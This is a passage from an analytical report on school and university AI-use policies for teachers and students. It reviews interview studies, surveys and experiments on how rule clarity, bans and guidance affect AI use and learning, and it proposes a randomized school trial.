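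*Amplifying Rural Educators' Perspectives* (Michel, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 high school educators in rural Arizona, Maine and North Carolina, recruited through email lists, personal contacts and a Maine education organization. Most only filled in a survey. The researchers interviewed six, in October and November 2024, and most of the remarks about rules come from those two-year-old interviews.

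In the large district, some teachers took encouragement to use AI as permission. A middle school science teacher reasoned that the district wanted staff to use AI, "so I won't get in trouble for using it". But teachers can't tell from encouragement alone which uses are allowed, and a principal may not share the district's enthusiasm. A special education teacher said her boss had told her the year before that she couldn't use AI. She did all her AI work through her school account so she could show the district a complete record if it asked.

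Teachers were also unsure what counted as plagiarism. Another special education teacher wanted the district to define it: "Is AI plagiarism or not?" She was talking at least partly about teachers' own use of AI, which she said some colleagues considered a sort of plagiarism. Academic integrity rules wouldn't necessarily cover that use, because a teacher who hands out a chatbot's worksheet isn't submitting it for a grade. Students may not see the difference. A substitute teacher told the researchers that students sometimes accused him of cheating when they saw him using ChatGPT.

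Uncertainty about approved tools had a simpler cause, which was poor communication from the district. The science teacher thought the district should publish a list of the programs it wanted staff to use. A literacy teacher said she wasn't sure at first whether MagicSchool AI was legitimate or "some company trying to sell me something". The district had already chosen the product, so an announcement would have helped her more than a new rule.

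Approving a tool doesn't settle what teachers may put into it. One middle school teacher removed names and personal details from students' assignments before pasting them into a chatbot for help with grading, and otherwise avoided entering anything confidential. A high school teacher entered test scores from students' special education reports into Google's Gemini, without names, and asked what strengths the scores showed. Both were trying to protect students' privacy, but the first teacher probably wouldn't have entered the special education scores.

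Teachers had also made their own rules for students, and these differed on essays edited by a chatbot. The special education teacher who kept careful records told her fourth graders that they could ask AI to help them say something "in a better way", as long as the ideas were theirs. The middle school teacher allowed AI while students were developing a skill, but not when he was testing whether they had mastered it. If a student had a chatbot polish every sentence of an essay, the first teacher would have accepted it, but the second would have objected if the essay was the final test of writing. Some of this difference is reasonable, since the two teach children of different ages and with different needs.

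The rural teachers responded to the lack of standards in different ways. One was waiting for direction from the state or district before using AI in teaching. Another found that a student had used ChatGPT on an assignment and wanted to teach the class about responsible use, but didn't have the materials for a full lesson. A third had gone back to "a lot of pencil and paper writing". This teacher also saw an advantage in being behind. They had read about the mandates and struggles in other school systems and were relieved that a school as small as theirs hadn't faced them.

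Some teachers also worried about parents. An Arizona teacher said that even with clear standards, "there's always that one parent" who would object to her using AI. She was the only one of Michel and colleagues' six interviewees to make this point, but an elementary teacher in the large district also expected a few parents to be "very upset" if they knew. A policy won't stop parents from objecting, but teachers could point to the school's decision instead of defending a personal choice.

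### Nine rules from university policies

Teachers and students can also struggle with written rules. For *Wording Matters*, researchers at the University of Iowa identified the most common university rules on students' use of AI, then asked teachers and students how they interpreted those rules.

An AI agent searched the websites of 101 highly ranked US universities and collected 694 policy and guidance documents. Two researchers analyzed 150 of these by hand. They read the first 20 separately, compared notes to draw up a list of rules, and divided up the rest, revising the list as they went. They ended up with nine rules and 432 example passages.

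AI agents used the examples to label the full collection. Three agents labeled it independently, a fourth checked their work, and a fifth resolved disagreements. A researcher then reviewed 342 of the 11,211 labels and confirmed 331 (97%). The researcher didn't look for passages the agents had missed, so the true counts could be higher.

| Rule for students | Universities with the rule (of 101) | Passages |
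|---|---|---|
| Check with your instructor before using AI | 101 | 2,508 |
| You are accountable for inaccurate, biased or unethical AI content | 98 | 1,420 |
| Disclose work created wholly or partly with AI | 96 | 1,841 |
| All work you submit must be your own | 93 | 831 |
| Never share sensitive or confidential information with AI | 92 | 1,344 |
| Don't use AI to generate any content | 91 | 990 |
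| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 | 1,121 |
| Unacceptable use brings academic penalties | 87 | 827 |
| Passing off AI content as your own is academic dishonesty | 77 | 329 |

Of the 101 universities, 91 had the rule against generating any content and 91 had the rule allowing specified uses, so at least 81 had both. The two rules don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers counted a university as having a rule if any one of its documents contained it, and some documents were templates offering instructors a choice of statements for their courses. But the median university had six documents from four different sources, such as the provost's office, the teaching center or an academic department. Students may therefore have trouble working out which rule applies to them, even if each document is clear on its own.

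### How teachers and students read them

The researchers interviewed 20 university teachers who already had AI policies for their courses, recruiting them through LinkedIn, direct emails and referrals. They also emailed several university mailing lists, received replies from 179 students and chose 20 who varied in subject and experience with AI. From nine rules, each person picked three or four that they found relevant, confusing, or hard to follow or enforce. The interviews therefore probably reveal more problems than an average student or teacher would have.

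The instruction to check with the instructor looks like the clearest of the nine, since it gives students a way to resolve any doubt. One teacher thought it reasonable in principle but impractical in a class of 200. An accounting student had avoided asking because he didn't want to be "a tattletale" or to learn that AI was forbidden while "everyone else is using it". He thought asking could get his classmates into trouble and put him at a disadvantage.

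The rule against passing off AI content as one's own is presumably meant to make students open about using AI, but it can have the opposite effect. One computer science student responded by hiding her use: "I pretend that I generate everything by myself." She expected instructors to consider students who disclosed AI use lazy and to give them lower grades. She seems to have understood what the rule prohibits, but it left unclear how an instructor would treat a student who disclosed using AI.

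Students were more comfortable with the rule that makes them accountable for errors in AI content. One said that responsibility "falls back on you, because you're the one submitting it". A sociology teacher applied the rule by grading work as submitted, whether or not its errors came from AI. She therefore did not have to prove that a student had used a chatbot, which she doubted detection software could do reliably. A physics teacher agreed that students were accountable but thought that, while the tools were new, teachers also had to show students what misuse looked like.

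Teachers and students both discussed disclosure more than any other rule. Several students found it easier than marking every AI-generated passage or handing over a full chat history, and one recalled an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations. Some teachers found disclosure statements too brief to be useful. A linguistics teacher said, "it's just not enough to say I use the tool", because she also needed to know what the student had used it for. In the essay example, "I used ChatGPT for editing" could mean that ChatGPT corrected commas, rewrote sentences or rearranged the argument.

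A better definition of acceptable use wouldn't remove one kind of uncertainty found in these interviews. A student may know exactly what a policy forbids but not how to show that they followed it, or what will happen if they admit using AI. To be clear in practice, a disclosure rule would have to specify how much detail students should give and whether what they disclose can affect their grade.

The researchers also conclude that wording can change how students act. The interviews make this plausible but don't test it, because everyone saw all nine rules, and the rules differ in what they require as well as in wording. For example, taking responsibility for errors is a different obligation from not claiming AI content as your own. The researchers summarize their findings in a matrix of the effects each rule had on teachers and students. The matrix gives every recorded effect equal weight,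 so readers can't tell how many people mentioned each one.

### How far the university findings apply to schools

The problems with asking the instructor probably carry over best to schools, because many have a similar rule. EdSurge's *What Happens When AI Policy Meets a Real Classroom?* (2026) reports that Jody Britten spent a year coding AI policies from more than 100 school districts. Her results, also published by EdSurge, show that 44.3% of the districts and schools she studied allowed AI only when the teacher permitted it. High school students have much the same reasons not to ask as the accounting student did.

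Other findings may transfer less well to schools. University students are mostly adults, and parents, who worried some of the schoolteachers, don't come up in the university findings. Only two teachers and five students chose to discuss confidentiality, the fewest for any of the nine rules. But schoolteachers handle children's records, and several in the study by Dangol and colleagues were careful about what they entered into AI tools.

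The nine rules also cover only students' use of AI, because the university researchers excluded policies on how instructors use it. They don't address many of the schoolteachers' questions, such as whether using AI to prepare a lesson is plagiarism. University instructors also usually write the AI rules for their own courses, while a schoolteacher may have to apply a district policy that someone else wrote. The findings are most useful to schools as a list of ways rules for students can go wrong.

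### Why rules may not be enough

Tench, Weinstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook* that educators need "agency, not just new rules", and that they should talk to students about AI more and police it less. The researchers, who work with the Center for Digital Thriving at Harvard's education school, surveyed more than 1,000 public school teachers and principals through RAND's nationally representative panels and interviewed 12 educators and 31 people aged 15 to 19. According to ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026), the survey took place in April and May 2025 and the student interviews from April to June 2026.

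Among those who had experienced a dilemma involving AI, 74% of teachers and 69% of principals described something related to cheating. These percentages exclude everyone who hadn't faced a dilemma, so they don't measure how common AI cheating was among all teachers' and principals' experiences.

Tench and colleagues argue that when teachers suspect students of using AI, they end up knowing less about what those students can do. A teacher may have a hunch that a piece of work involved AI, which Tench and colleagues call "AI-dar", but neither the teacher nor the student can prove whether it did. Some students then hide their use of AI, while others deliberately write below their ability to avoid suspicion. Students also suspect teachers of using AI to grade papers, plan lessons and write recommendation letters, Tench said in an interview for *3 Ways To Shift AI Mindset From Suspicion to Productivity*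 (Ofgang, 2026).

A clearer policy wouldn't necessarily break this cycle, because it wouldn't make AI use easier to detect. Some educators also felt limited by their school's AI policy, whether it encouraged or restricted AI. The researchers recommend asking students what they use AI for instead of assuming, and offer five free classroom activities to start the discussion.

One of the activities, Align on the Line, is for cases where the rules are unclear. Students list possible uses of AI, map where each one falls and then decide where to draw the line. Before an essay assignment, a class could discuss separately whether students may use AI to correct commas, rewrite sentences or rearrange an argument. Many official policies don't distinguish between these uses. Students would hear the teacher's reasons before they started writing, and the teacher would learn which uses students hadn't realized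 were a problem.

The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for this solution. The survey and interviews describe how suspicion affects classrooms, but they didn't test the activities. The center also runs a training course for educators that teaches the same approach, so it has an interest in promoting that approach. Lydia Bach, a 12th grade student, told ABC News that she has "a lot more faith in teachers" who discuss AI openly, which is encouraging but only one student's view.

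Teachers may also find the conversations harder than the researchers expect. Tench and colleagues write that teachers don't need to become AI experts, because the necessary skills are relational ones they use every day. But one rural educator surveyed by Michel and colleagues wrote that a lot of teachers are uneasy about such conversations because they lack experience with AI or are wary of it themselves. Skill at talking to teenagers might be enough to discuss why a student felt pressure to cheat, but it would help less in deciding whether using a particular chatbot feature amounts to having the chatbot write the essay.

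### Fairness between classrooms

If each teacher decides what AI use is acceptable, students can face different consequences for the same behavior. One teacher might praise a student for editing an essay with AI, while another might open an integrity case. Pat Yongpradit, who led TeachAI, made a similar argument in Education Week in 2024, saying that district officials and principals who avoid the major questions about AI use invite confusion and inequity. A teacher and class can agree on a clear rule, but the students' other teachers may set different ones.

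Teachers also differ in how prepared they are to make these decisions. In the large district, Dangol et al. found that teachers with training or helpful colleagues were better able to explore AI, while others avoided it because they lacked support or were unsure. What students learn about AI could therefore depend on which teacher they have.

A common rule doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. One student told the university researchers that students wouldn't follow a complete ban, because she had seen others "getting away with it, and even getting better grades". Enforcement also often depends on individual judgment. A public policy teacher relied on his own perceptions to spot AI writing, and the linguistics teacher acknowledged that her sense of what it looks like might be biased. Such bias could do more harm under a strict ban, because more uses of AI would count as misconduct.

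The case for shared rules is therefore strongest for how schools handle suspected AI misuse. A district could decide what evidence an accusation requires, how a student can respond and what the penalties are, so that accused students go through the same process in every class. Teachers could still choose how much AI help each assignment allows.

Dangol and colleagues suggest that districts and states write acceptable-use policies with teachers. This would give teachers some of the agency that the Harvard researchers want for them, without leaving each teacher to work alone. The MIT Teaching Systems Lab (2025) advises school leaders to put the school year in the policy's name, so that nobody mistakes it for "the forever policy", and to ask students, parents and teachers for feedback. It also suggests that teachers try an approach for one unit or semester and tell students that it may change.

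## Whether clearer rules change what people do

People who call for clearer AI policies assume that teachers and students would act differently if they understood the rules. Gallup has found that young people with clear rules use AI more, but the rules may not be the reason. University experiments suggest that specific instructions can change how students use AI, but none compared a clear rule with a vague one. There seem to be no experiments on AI rules in K–12 schools.

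### Clear rules and AI use

In 2025, Gallup reported that students whose schools had clear AI policies were "notably more likely" than others to use AI regularly. It gave percentages only for young workers. Among those whose employer had an extremely clear policy that didn't prohibit AI, 55% used AI for work at least weekly, compared with 26% to 44% of those with less clear policies and 13% of those with none.

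These figures leave out workers whose employers banned AI. A clear ban would presumably reduce use, so the comparison is about clear permission. Another Gallup result also suggests that permission matters more than clarity. Among students whose schools allowed AI, 53% thought they would need to know how to use it in their future jobs, compared with 43% of those whose schools had no clear policy and 36% of those whose schools banned it. If clarity mattered more, the students under a ban should have answered more like those whose schools allowed AI.

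Gallup also wrote that unclear rules were "likely contributing to adverse outcomes", citing the 32% of students who thought most or all of their classmates used AI when they weren't supposed to. But the report doesn't compare answers to this question between students with clear and unclear rules. The share was slightly higher among high school students (35%), even though they were more likely than middle school students to have rules (54% against 45%). High school students also used AI more, so this isn't evidence that rules encourage cheating.

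The main association for teachers comes from Ash and Senseman, who found that formal guidance on making student materials encouraged AI use more often than informal guidance did (69% against 51%). These figures reflect teachers' views of what the guidance said. They don't show that teachers with formal guidance used AI more or found the guidance clearer.

### The link to burnout

Ash and Senseman also write that ambiguity about AI "has a lasting impact on educators", because unrealistic and unclear expectations are associated with more burnout. That finding is about expectations in general. In Gallup's full report, 77% of teachers who thought the expectations for excellent teaching were unrealistic were frequently burned out, compared with 21% of those who found them extremely realistic. Expectations can be clear without being realistic, however, and Gallup doesn't give separate burnout figures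 for teachers with and without AI guidance.

The closest result comes from a Gallup survey that asked teachers how well school leaders communicate about school policies, which could include AI policies. Among teachers who rated this communication very good or excellent, 27% were frequently burned out, compared with 65% of those who rated it fair or poor. Poor communication may wear teachers down, but exhausted teachers may also rate communication more harshly. Because Gallup asked about both in the same survey, it can't determine which came first or whether any effect lasts.

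### When students know the rule and ignore it

Other research suggests that knowing the rules makes little difference. In *Student Perceptions of AI-Assisted Writing and Academic Integrity*, Lund and colleagues (2025) surveyed 401 US university students in April 2024 and found no significant relationship between students' awareness of AI policies and their use of AI in writing (p = 0.549). If no relationship existed, a result at least this strong would still appear about 55% of the time, and researchers usually look for less than 5%. Students' ethical beliefs did predict their answers, so Lund and colleagues recommend teaching ethics over relying on rules. Yocam and colleagues cite the study as a reason for K–12 schools to focus on AI literacy instead of policy.

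The study only weakly supports that conclusion, because it may not have measured behavior. Lund and colleagues combined three items about using AI to write a full paper, write a section and revise, and called the result actual use. But the questionnaire they describe asked students how serious a form of misconduct various activities were. They also explain one result by saying that students who consider AI ethical are "less likely to frame its use as misconduct", which makes sense only if the scores are ratings of misconduct. If the scores measure use, that result means students who approve of AI use it less, the opposite of what the researchers conclude.

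Even with a sound measure, the result wouldn't show that rules have no effect. Students who learn of a ban should use AI less and those who learn that AI is allowed should use it more, so the effects could cancel out in a survey that mixes the two groups. The sample was also mostly graduate students, and recipients could forward the survey to others, so the result is weak evidence about 14-year-olds.

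Kim and colleagues' interviews are better evidence that students can know a rule and still not follow it. Many of the 20 undergraduates interviewed said they knew the course policy but followed one that made more sense to them. Several also broke their own rules, so having ethical beliefs doesn't guarantee that students will act on them either.

Students expect rules to affect their use of AI. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, asked students at Middlebury College in Vermont how likely they would be to use AI under different hypothetical policies. Their stated likelihood was 39 percentage points lower under an explicit ban than under unrestricted use. Both policies were clear, so the gap reflects the rules' strictness. Among the same students, 19% said the AI rules in their courses were unclear, while only 31% knew how to cite AI properly. Most would therefore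 have had trouble following even a clear rule that required citation.

### Why an association can mislead

People with clear rules can use AI more even if the rules have no effect. For example, better-funded schools may be more likely to have both clear policies and AI training. This table uses invented numbers to show how that would work.

| Invented example | Students with clear rules | Of these, weekly AI users | Students without clear rules | Of these, weekly AI users |
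|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 students in well-funded schools | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| 1,000 students in poorly funded schools | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| All 2,000 students | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) |

Within each type of school, students with and without clear rules use AI equally often. In the combined figures, AI use is 18 points higher among students with clear rules, but only because most of them attend well-funded schools, where AI use is more common. If a pollster published only the bottom row, clear rules would appear to increase AI use.

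Something like this could well be happening in the real data. In Gallup's 2025 survey, students in richer counties were more likely to report that their school had AI rules. They were also more likely to say it allowed AI, with 39% saying so in the richest counties and 15% in the poorest. Comparing students within each income group would help, but it would not remove unmeasured differences, such as how enthusiastic a principal is.

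Causation could also run the other way. A student who uses a chatbot every day has more reason to learn the rules than one who never uses one. Frequent users would then be more likely to say the rules are clear, even if the rules did not affect how much they used AI.

Finally, students report their own AI use, and the rules may affect how honestly they do so. *Wording Matters* suggests that some wordings can lead students to hide their use. A survey could then record a drop in AI use that never happened.

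### Experiments with instructions

Random assignment solves the first two problems because chance determines who gets which rule. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports the best experiment on written instructions, two trials in Chile with about 300 econometrics students who all had access to a chatbot built for their course.

Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails promoting the chatbot. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, but exam scores didn't change. Before the final, a new random half received three emails on how to use it well. These included prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, explain concepts step by step and set practice questions. Tutor-style use rose by 10 points and final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

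The second set of emails did not increase the use of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Gallegos's summary for the research network J-PAL, *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*. Students faced no penalty for ignoring the emails' advice, so the trial can't show whether students obey rules. It does suggest that instructions work better when they describe specific ways to use AI, which a policy calling only for "responsible" use doesn't do.

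*Beyond Access* (Amanlou et al., 2026), a smaller study in Tehran, came closer to testing rules. The researchers gave one group of statistics students training and six kinds of rules for using a chatbot, such as asking for reasoning before answers and checking its output. Another group used the same chatbot freely. Judging by the chat logs, the trained group followed an average of 3.21 of the six kinds of rules and the other group 2.43. Logs are better evidence than students' own accounts, but the researchers balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students randomly, and only 32 students had usable logs.

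The differences between the groups look larger rule by rule. All of the guided students asked for reasoning before answers, compared with 22% of the others. But the percentages for all the rules add up to averages of about 3.8 and 2.3 rules per student, which match a second analysis in which Amanlou and colleagues moved four students between groups according to how they had behaved. Sorting students by whether they follow rules makes the rules look more effective. The study also can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the training.

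### Experiments with bans and permission

In *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield (2025) compared allowing AI with banning it in two sections of an economics course they taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The 29 students in one section could use AI if they disclosed it, and received guidance on using it well. The 28 students in the other section could not use it. Exam scores did not differ detectably, though a study this small could easily miss a difference of several points. The instructors had also chosen which section got which rule.

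Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that the ban probably didn't stop students from using AI on homework. The ban was also less clear than they suggest. The syllabus prohibited AI "as a substitute for your authentic intellectual and creative work", and a student could reasonably think this allowed them to ask a chatbot to correct the commas in an essay.

Utah State University's introductory programming course banned AI in fall 2023 and 2024, then allowed unrestricted use in fall 2025 as long as students could explain their code in a weekly 15-minute interview. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) found that students pasted in a larger share of their code after the change, but exam scores did not change significantly.

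This rule avoids the problem of where to draw the line, because students only have to show that they understand what they hand in. The results don't show how well the rule itself works, because the course also moved its lectures to video, used class time for exercises, and made the interviews count for 70% of each assignment grade. AI tools also improved between 2024 and 2025, so students might have pasted more code even under the old ban.

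How students use AI may matter more for learning than whether a rule allows it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at Middlebury in which students studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Students with AI did better on a test taken without it. A week later, the gains remained for those who had used AI as a tutor but had faded for those who had it write for them. A school policy that distinguishes between these two uses might do more for learning than a ban or general permission.

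The most ambitious experiment was cut short. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (Benedek and Sziklai, 2025) describes a course at Corvinus University of Budapest in which a randomly chosen half of the students could use AI in class and in exams. The others took their tests on offline computers. To keep grading fair, the instructors raised the marks of whichever group did worse until the averages matched. Students still objected, because those with AI could earn the same grades with less studying. About a dozen went to the media, and one appealed to a government official. A week before the exam period, the university let everyone use AI, which ended the comparison before the main test.

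None of these studies measured cheating directly or reported how often teachers falsely accused students of using AI, although these problems are two of the main reasons schools give for wanting clearer rules.

### A feasible study in schools

A useful experiment would make a rule clearer without making it stricter or more lenient. District officials could use their existing policy to answer 20 common questions, such as how much a chatbot may edit a student's essay. Half the schools, chosen at random, would receive the policy with these answers added. The rest would keep the old text for a year and then get the new one. Both groups would spend the same time discussing their version, so that any difference comes from the text.

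Protests like those in Budapest would be less likely here, because no student would lose access to AI by lottery. Some students who had interpreted the old policy generously might still feel they had lost something. Benedek and Sziklai recommend telling students about an experiment before they enroll and giving them a way to opt out, and schools could do the same for parents. Everyone in a school should get the same version, since students and teachers would share the new text with each other.

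The researchers could measure four things:

- **Understanding:** how often teachers and students judge the 20 cases as the officials did.
- **AI use:** what students do in the district's own chatbot, with their consent, plus an anonymous survey about other tools.
- **False accusations:** whether teachers would open a misconduct case over sample essays. The researchers would know exactly how much AI help each essay had, which real disciplinary records can't show.
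- **Learning:** how well students write in class without AI.

About 60 schools would be enough to detect a fairly large change in how clear teachers find the policy. In fall 2025, 36% of US teachers with a policy called it very or extremely clear. If the new text raised that share to 50% and teachers' answers were independent, the researchers would need about 190 teachers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. But colleagues tend to answer alike. With 20 teachers per school and an assumed correlation of 0.1 between their answers, each group would need to be 2.9 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 560 teachers in 28 schools. Effects on students' writing would probably be smaller and require more schools.

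Researchers could run a cheaper but weaker test using Ohio's July 2026 deadline for adopting AI policies, by comparing how teachers' answers changed there and in neighboring states that had no such deadline. They would need a special survey, because Ohio has about 3.5% of the US population and a national sample of 2,000 teachers would include only about 70 from the state. The comparison would test the effect of requiring a policy rather than the effect of making it clearer, since Ohio's law doesn't require the policy to be clear.
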